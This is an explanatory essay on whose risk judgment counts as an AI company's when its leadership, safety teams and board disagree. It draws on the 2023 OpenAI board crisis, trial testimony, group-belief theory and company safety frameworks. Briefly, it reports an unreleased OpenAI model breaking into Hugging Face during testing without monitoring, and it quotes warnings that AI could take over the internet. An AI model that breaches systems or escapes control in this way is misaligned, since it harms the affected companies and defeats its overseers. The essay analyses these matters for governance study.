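# Whose risk judgment counts as an AI company's when its leadership, safety teams and board disagree

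## The people inside an AI company who can judge its risks differently

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They also publish warnings that criminals could use these models to build weapons or break into computer networks, and that later versions could escape human control. A company issues such warnings in its own name, as though it held one opinion about how dangerous its technology is. Its *stated position* is what it says about risk in its own name.

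The people who run, staff and own an AI company often hold different opinions about its risks. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported that some researchers think the leading companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety measures fall behind. *Internal dissent* is disagreement with a company's stated position by people inside it, whether or not outsiders can see it. An outsider who wants to know Anthropic's or OpenAI's view of the danger has to decide whose judgment counts.

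### What each party sees, and what it has at stake

The chief executive and senior managers have the widest view. They know the finances, the plans for the next model and what governments and business partners tell them in private, though most of the technical evidence reaches them as a summary. They also have the most money at stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose who owned what when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its figures are unusually exact. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven co-founders held roughly 240 million shares before the sale and planned to sell about 3.4 million. At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion, and the shares for sale were less than 2% of it.

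A founder's fortune depends almost entirely on the company's future, which gives a founder reasons to fear both delay and disaster. Managers can calculate the cost of delay. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A catastrophe would cost far more, but it may never happen, and nobody can enter it in next quarter's accounts. That is a reason to suspect managers of leaning towards optimism, though it doesn't show what any one of them believes.

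Safety staff are the employees whose job is to study, test for or reduce the risks of the company's models. They see evidence first-hand, including failed tests, odd behaviour left out of summaries, and refused requests for more time. They usually know less about what rivals are about to release. Many own shares, and anyone who resigns in protest loses both a salary and access to the models, which can discourage them from pressing their concerns. They may also have a reason to overstate risks, since their budgets and professional standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

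The line between safety staff and management is not always clear. Christopher Olah, for example, leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. He is also a co-founder, with a stake about as large as the chief executive's.

Most of the remaining employees (engineers, salespeople, policy staff) see only one part of the business. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. The Tech Portal reports that employees who weren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while the founders had to wait up to a year. Employees also get a special class of share that lets them vote on a few matters, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. On thezvi's reading, the employees and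 founders together could overrule the trust that sits above the board.

Directors see what managers choose to bring them, plus whatever they think to ask for. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They presumably rely on staff to tell them what the model tests found. The board also overlaps with management. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, has a seat. Directors' stakes in the company vary a good deal. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, held 9,410 shares, worth around $780,000 at the offer price, although a charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more.

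Some AI companies have another body above the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company must make before it sells shares to the American public, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a group of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect and remove a majority of directors, currently four of seven. The trustees have less reason than anyone else in the structure to play down a danger, but they also have little direct contact with the evidence. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can replace directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has a roughly similar position. The OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive in November 2023 remains the best-known case of a disagreement inside an AI company becoming public.

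Investors know the least, with some exceptions. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price. They also sell it computing power and build competing models, so a slower Anthropic would hurt them as investors and suppliers but help them as competitors. Members of the public who buy shares have only the published documents to judge from and little say. All the ordinary voting shares, including those owned by the founders and other insiders, carry 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, and a special share held jointly by the founders carries the rest. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic tells these buyers that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from theirs.

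A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone. thezvi jokes that if Anthropic kills everybody, its stock and bonds will perform identically. A high share price is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of the worst outcomes.

### A risk estimate and a release decision

Two colleagues who argue over whether to release a model may disagree about how risky it is or about what to do given that risk. A *risk estimate* is how likely someone thinks a given harm is. A *release decision* is the choice to train, use or publish a model, and it depends on both the risk estimate and how a person weighs benefits, harms and what rivals will do.

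A simple calculation shows how much the two can differ. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the company releases the model, and *q* the chance if it doesn't, which is above zero because a rival may release something similar. Let *H* be the harm from a catastrophe and *B* the benefit of release. Someone who only compares expected gains and losses will favour release when *B* is greater than (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

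Now take two managers who both put *p* at 5% and both value the benefit at 2% of the harm. One thinks that rivals will press ahead regardless and puts *q* at 4%. For her, release adds one percentage point of risk, less than the benefit is worth, so she votes yes. The other thinks that holding back would remove the danger altogether. For him release adds five points, and he votes no. They share an estimate of *p* and split on the decision. A third manager thinks the situation is dire, with *p* at 20% and *q* at 19%. She votes yes alongside the first, although her estimate is four times as high. (Real decisions are messier. A company can release a model to a few customers, or wait a month and test again.)

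In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. "Safe enough" describes a release decision, and nobody can work out the underlying risk estimate from the phrase. The same is true of Dario Amodei's pledge on the day the shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", but he didn't say how much confidence is enough.

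Critics can also conflate a company's estimate of the risks with its decision to proceed. The Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *"AI 위험해도 계속 개발" 무책임한 앤트로픽 투자보고서*, called Anthropic irresponsible for listing grave dangers in the prospectus while intending to keep building. OhmyNews objects to the decision but doesn't dispute the estimate, since its complaint depends on the dangers being real.

### Where a company states its position

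A company has several places in which to talk about risk, and different people answer for what it says in each.

| Kind of statement | What it contains | Who usually signs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The company's assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose | The company, seldom a named person |
| Model documentation (a "model card" or "system card") | Test results and known limits of one model | The company, sometimes with a list of contributors |
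| Safety policy | The tests and safeguards it promises before training or release | The company, after senior managers or the board approve it |
| Executive essay or speech | One leader's view of where the technology is going | The executive |
| Lobbying | Letters, testimony and proposals to lawmakers | An executive or the head of policy |
| Prospectus | The disclosures that securities law requires | The chief executive, the senior finance officers and most of the directors |

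Safety staff do much of the work behind risk reports and model documentation, but their names rarely matter in those documents. If only the company's name appears at the top, readers can't tell whether the people who ran the tests agree with the summary.

A company also describes the same danger differently depending on the kind of document. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks of all kinds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

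The page count is not a reliable measure of how alarmed the company is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Readers of this list interpreted it in opposite ways. David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was describing something well beyond an ordinary technology risk. thezvi, who has followed Anthropic's earlier statements closely, thought it was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business. Both readings are possible because "could pose" fits a 1% chance as well as a 30% one.

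Amodei writes more freely under his own name. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". That month he also warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of directing a swarm of software agents able to take over the entire internet. The risk factors in the prospectus, by contrast, repeatedly refer to possible damage to "our business". Securities law pushes companies towards that framing, so the difference in tone doesn't necessarily mean that Amodei and the company's lawyers disagree. But an outsider who relies on the prospectus alone will get a different impression of Anthropic from someone who relies on the essay.

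Other companies may also produce such material. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had submitted its own confidential prospectus but had not made a final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

### Why outsiders want one judgment per company

Outsiders mostly deal with an AI company as a unit. A regulator licenses or fines the whole firm and has little use for knowing that its staff disagree. A rival deciding whether to slow down wants to know whether the company will slow down too. Investors buy shares in the whole company, and what it says about safety can affect the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the stock lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' interests against a wider public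 purpose.

AI companies know that partners, regulators and investors pay attention to what they say. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) argue that companies' definitions of "artificial general intelligence" are political instruments that help set the terms on which these groups can demand proof that a model is capable or safe. Their argument is about definitions, but it applies easily to statements about risk.

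Theorists who model competition between developers want a single judgment for a different reason, to keep the mathematics manageable. An influential case is the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic actor tends to decide, and the step is taken more often than it should be. Suppose the step is harmful, and each actor has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If five actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins from the parallel with auctions, in which the winning bidder has often overestimated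 the item's value.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a norm against acting alone as a remedy, but it has been criticized. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their concession that the historical record doesn't clearly support the norm. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem need not arise for actors who allow for the possibility that they are wrong.

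The model of the unilateralist's curse gives each actor one estimate, which is reasonable for a scientist working alone. In an AI company, though, the chief executive might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the head of safety at 20%, and the result of modelling several developers will depend on which number the modeller uses. The curse doesn't simply recur inside the company, because an engineer who thinks a system is safe can't normally release it on her own. The people who doubt that a system is safe may not be the ones with the authority to decide on its release.

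One view is that a company's risk judgment belongs to whoever is authorised to decide, because that person or body commits everyone else. Another is that it belongs to the safety staff, because they are closest to the evidence. People more suspicious of what anyone at the company says would infer its judgment from what it spends, delays and releases. The last view is that a company has no single judgment about risk and should publish the spread of views among its people.

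## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back. They explained very little at the time, and many onlookers assumed that a cautious board had taken on a reckless chief executive and lost. Several of the people involved have since testified in *Musk v. Altman*, which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk took to trial in April and May 2026, and their evidence only partly supports that view.

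A nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Three members ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology. The independent directors held no shares, according to OpenAI (2023), and the board was responsible for the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can match people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity.

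### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman in a video call at noon the next day. They left Brockman out of the call and planned to remove him as chair but let him keep his job. He quit, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others left too, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

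The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples, and people at the company began to offer their own explanations, which Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* collected as they appeared. On Saturday Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some employees took to mean that the company was moving too fast. Later that day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

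Murati, meanwhile, was working to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and issued a second statement standing by their decision. Shear posted that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". In three days OpenAI's directors and executives had given at least four accounts of the dismissal, all in some official capacity.

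Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would support Altman wherever he ended up, and that Sunday the company offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. The venture investors had no such fallback. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that some of them were exploring legal action to force the directors to reverse course, that Thrive Capital was leading an effort to reinstate Altman, and that within a day of Shear's appointment Vinod Khosla, an early backer, had called on him to quit.

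On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By 5:10 pm Eastern time, 738 of about 770 employees had signed it, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. By the end of the day, The Irish Times' sources put the count at 747 of 770, or 97%. Murati's name came first, and the signatories also included Sutskever, who had just publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

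The executives also confronted the directors in person. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting at which Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit.

On 21 November, the directors agreed to rehire Altman, and OpenAI announced his return the next day, as DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board, whose other members were the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. Altman became a director again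 in March 2024.

### What the participants said under oath

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his questioning by lawyers in October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures from the board gave him that majority. The independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots, and he produced a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. Sutskever testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away if he had known about them.

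The memo relied on Murati more than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from her. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, Sutskever agreed that several of the memo's claims also came from Murati and that he had not checked them. One was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had cited Lightcap as the source, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He told Eddy that it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people the memo named. He also said the dismissal was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

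He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He did not say he had stopped believing what he wrote in the memo.

Murati thought badly of Altman's management but wanted him to stay. In September 2022 she had sent him a list of complaints about "constant panic" and shifting priorities. When lawyers asked her in a video deposition whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" after a long pause, The Standard reported. She also testified that she had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology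 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted, according to ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

Murati agreed with much of the directors' complaint about Altman but opposed dismissing him, a consistent if uncomfortable position. Toner was less charitable. In her account, Field reported, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

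Toner said that no single event led to the decision. She said the directors had seen a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and of resistance to their supervision, and that Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point. McCauley also testified about the decision, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that the former directors faulted Altman's honesty and integrity.

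Toner differed sharply from the executives over what OpenAI was for. They warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would contradict its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

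Altman denied being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put the former directors' accusations to him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor said Altman had been forthright with the new board about his conflicts of interest. Outside court, OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination".

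Nearly all these witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Achiam and Taylor, who defended OpenAI, both held positions there. Molo cited eight people, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others. Their accounts were not all independent, since much of what Sutskever knew had come from Murati.

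### The deployment safety board

OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that one new model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

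Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, and Eddy's questions identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo. The memo adds almost no evidence on this point beyond Murati's word. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or even whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. He told Eddy that he had thought he knew, but only secondhand.

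Murati's evidence is much stronger, because she spoke to both men herself. It supports the claim that Altman told her something untrue about a safety check. It is harder to establish that he knew it was untrue, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers or heard what he wanted to hear. Ortutay and O'Brien's account of his day of testimony includes his general denial but no specific answer to the allegation.

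The model was reviewed before release, but the episode still matters a good deal to the question of whose judgment counts. An executive who wrongly believes the lawyers have waived a review will make a release decision with a false picture of what the company has tested, however careful she is.

The directors had run into similar problems. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony calls for some caution because she works for one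 of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her complaint resembles Toner's.

### Was it a fight over safety?

Some evidence supports the view that the directors acted out of alarm about AI. On the first weekend, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how quickly to turn the technology into products and how to limit harm to the public (Mollman, 2023, *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*). Platformer pointed to Toner and McCauley's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had funded early research on AI's long-term dangers. At the trial, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. During the crisis, in a text not written for a court, Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand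 on agi".

The denials are more specific. Within three days, a safety dispute was ruled out by both Lightcap, a member of Altman's management team, and Shear, whom the directors who fired Altman had just hired. Neither had taken part in the decision, so both were relaying what others had told them. Murati, who had been much closer to it, called her own criticism of Altman "completely management related".

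The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The firm also concluded that the directors' first public statement had described their reasons accurately, that they had acted within their powers but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm's client had already rehired Altman, and the summary contains none of the evidence, but its account of the directors' motives agrees with Toner's.

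The alliances don't fit a split between cautious and reckless people either. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported asking her to leave the board. A month later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about this, while he remembers Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

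In their testimony, Toner, Murati and Sutskever describe a dispute over whether Altman told people the truth. They don't accuse him of underestimating the chance of a disaster, and the directors may have estimated the risk much as he did. But some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews, and directors can't estimate risk reliably if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about such reviews. Lightcap and Shear were therefore accurate, in a narrow sense, when they denied a disagreement about how dangerous the models were. They still left outsiders with the wrong impression, because they gave no hint that the directors doubted what Altman had told them about safety reviews.

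### The verdict of May 2026

The trial did not settle whose account was true. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose as a charity and enriching themselves, and he wanted Altman removed. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

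Molo told the jurors in his closing argument that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman. They deliberated for about two hours and did not have to decide whether they believed Altman. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned the charity and its money, not whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023, which was background to the case.

### What outsiders could have known at each stage

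| Date | What had become public | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The directors' claim that Altman had not been candid | Any example, or the names of those who had complained |
| 18–19 November 2023 | Anonymous talk of a safety dispute, then denials from Lightcap and Shear | Sutskever's memo, Murati's part in it and the merger talks |
| 20–22 November 2023 | The staff letter, Sutskever's apology, the new board | The reasons why individual people had signed or changed sides |
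| March 2024 | WilmerHale's conclusions in summary | The interviews and documents behind them |
| March 2025 | Hagey's account of the safety approvals and of Murati's role | Sworn confirmation |
| May 2026 | Testimony from both sides, private texts, parts of the memo | A court's finding on who told the truth |

In their letter of November 2023, the staff attacked the way the directors had handled Altman's dismissal and said that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Employees could sign without believing that Altman had been candid, and most couldn't tell whether he had been, since the directors had refused to give their reasons. An outsider at the time could easily have misread the letter as a poll in which 97% of employees sided with Altman, and OpenAI's lawyers still cited it in his favour at the trial.

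The signatories also had strong practical reasons to sign. Their employer seemed about to collapse, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and colleagues were watching who signed. According to The Irish Times, staff had put growing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. He and Murati both signed, although they had supplied much of the case against Altman. The first person on the list did not think Altman was always honest, but readers could not have known that from the names they saw that Monday.

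## The view that the authorised decision-maker's judgment is the company's

The simplest way to settle whose judgment counts is to ask who has the authority to commit the company. If a chief executive is authorised to decide that a model is safe enough to release, her judgment is the company's, and an engineer who thinks otherwise disagrees with the company. People treat other institutions the same way. When the US Supreme Court rules five to four, the ruling belongs to the whole court, and people don't treat the split as a measure of the court's confidence.

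Much of the case for treating the authorised decision-maker's judgment as the company's comes from how badly the main alternative in philosophy fits committees and companies. That alternative is the *summative view*, on which a group believes something only if most or all of its members do. If it were right, we could find out what Anthropic or OpenAI thinks about risk from a good staff survey.

### Joint acceptance

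In *Modelling Collective Belief* (1987), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagined a college whose library committee and food committee happen to have the same members. Most of them privately think the college serves too much starch. The food committee has discussed the matter and holds that view, while the library committee has never considered it and has no opinion. Because the members and their private beliefs are the same in both cases, those beliefs can't explain the difference between the committees.

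Gilbert attributes the difference to *joint acceptance*, the members' commitment to let a claim stand as the group's view, whatever each privately thinks. In her later work she says the members are jointly committed to believe the claim "as a body". No member can cancel this commitment alone, and each owes it to the others to act accordingly. If someone on the food committee tells the kitchen "we think the menu is fine", her colleagues have grounds to rebuke her, but not if she says that she *personally* thinks so.

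The thousands of people at an AI company never meet to commit themselves to anything. Gilbert allows for this, because people can jointly commit to let a particular person or body settle questions for them. Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher, made this point central to his theory in *Group Beliefs* (1992). He used the term "operative members" for the people authorised by a group's rules to form its views. The group believes a claim only if they accept it, while everyone else need only go along with it. An Anthropic engineer takes on roughly this obligation to go along when she joins. She can tell a customer that she has doubts about a model, but she can't say that Anthropic has doubts if the people entitled to decide have decided otherwise.

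Executives already attribute judgments to their companies in this way. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). His explanation could be true even if a few engineers had guessed correctly, because it concerns the estimate OpenAI acted on. On the authority view, then, a judgment can be the company's own and still be badly wrong.

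### The discursive dilemma

A committee vote can give different answers depending on which question the members vote on. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo have to advise on a new model. They agree that the risk is unacceptable if the model has the dangerous ability and the safeguards would fail. Ada believes both. Ben thinks the model has the ability but trusts the safeguards. Cleo thinks the safeguards would fail but that the model doesn't have the ability.

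| | The model has the dangerous ability | The safeguards would fail | The risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Although each of the three is consistent, the majority holds inconsistent views: that the model is capable of harm, that nothing would stop it, and that the risk is acceptable.

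If the committee votes on the two premises and then draws the conclusion, it judges the risk unacceptable and the company holds the model back. If it votes only on the conclusion, it judges the risk acceptable and the company releases the model. The members and their evidence are the same in both cases, so the company's judgment depends on the voting procedure. An outsider could interview all three members at length and still not know which judgment was the company's without knowing which procedure the committee used.

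The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts in the 1980s. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later generalised it as the *discursive dilemma*. It is more common than it looks. If each of three members is equally likely to accept or reject each premise, independently of everything else, the dilemma arises 6 times in 64, or about 9% of the time. If each is 70% likely to accept each premise, it arises about 13% of the time. In a very large committee whose members are each 60% likely to accept each premise, it is almost certain, since about 60% will accept each one but only 36% will accept both. (Real committee members talk to one another, which makes their votes less independent and often removes the split before anyone votes.)

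Voting on premises produced the cautious answer for Ada, Ben and Cleo, but it can also produce the reckless one. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy since April 2025, OpenAI tracks severe risks in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Suppose Ada thinks the model is too dangerous only in the first category, Ben only in the second, and Cleo only in the third. Two of the three will vote that the risk is acceptable in each category, so a committee that votes by category will clear the model even though all its members think it is unsafe to release.

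In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that no voting rule gets round the problem. When claims are logically connected, as these are, no procedure can do all of the following: cope with any consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, settle each claim by the same rule using only members' opinions on that claim, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A group that votes on the premises, for example, no longer consults its members about the conclusion. If a company gives its chief executive the last word, it doesn't count people equally, but its judgments will be consistent if hers are.

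The strongest argument for the authority view is that counting members' opinions can produce an incoherent result, so something else has to determine what the company thinks. The obvious candidate is the decision procedure its people already recognise. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that an organisation with such a procedure can have judgments of its own, provided it keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them. Those judgments still depend on what the members think, but nobody can work them out by polling the members on each claim. The procedure is also practical, because it survives when staff leave and gives a regulator somebody to hold to the result.

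List and Pettit's theory gives more support to counting a committee's judgment as the company's than to counting an all-powerful chief executive's. They credit Thomas Hobbes with the idea that people become one body by authorising a single representative to speak for them, but find it rather thin, because the group's judgment is then just the representative's. Gilbert's theory applies to anyone the members have authorised. List and Pettit's is most interesting where a procedure combines several people's reasons, so it matters how each company actually arranges its decisions.

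### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Internal and external experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum, for model releases |
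| Who stands above them | The board, which can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee, which can review one | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some risk reports | Presumably Google's management and Alphabet's board |
| What happens to dissent | OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, with no stated duty to record a minority view | Internal feedback goes to the decision-makers, then to the board and the trust | The steps for accepting a risk include no duty to record it |

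OpenAI's lines of authority are the easiest to follow. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, a reorganisation put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges the premises separately, first whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Its chair makes any final decision the group needs, so there may never be a vote. The group's recommendation then goes to the chief executive, who makes what OpenAI calls the "go/no-go" decision.

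The chief executive can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the chair and members for one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting to leadership depends on it for reappointment.

Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and the chief executive decides whether to accept it. If the group found the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive released the model anyway, the release decision would clearly be OpenAI's, but it would be less clear whose risk estimate counted as the company's. OpenAI may have judged the risk to be high and accepted it, or the chief executive may have replaced the group's estimate with a lower one. The first reading fits the rules better, since a person can accept a risk without disputing its size. On that reading, even under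 the authority view, OpenAI's risk estimate is the one made by an advisory committee.

The board is above the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, the company said its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can ask for more information only if it knows that information exists, and the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 complained of this difficulty. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained one safeguard, a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security.

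OpenAI promises to document the reports the Safety Advisory Group receives, the group's decision and its reasoning. Its governance rules don't require the record to show whether the group's members disagreed, or why the minority objected. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and they may report violations of the framework. These options help someone who thinks a colleague broke the rules much more than someone who thinks everybody followed the rules but got the risk wrong.

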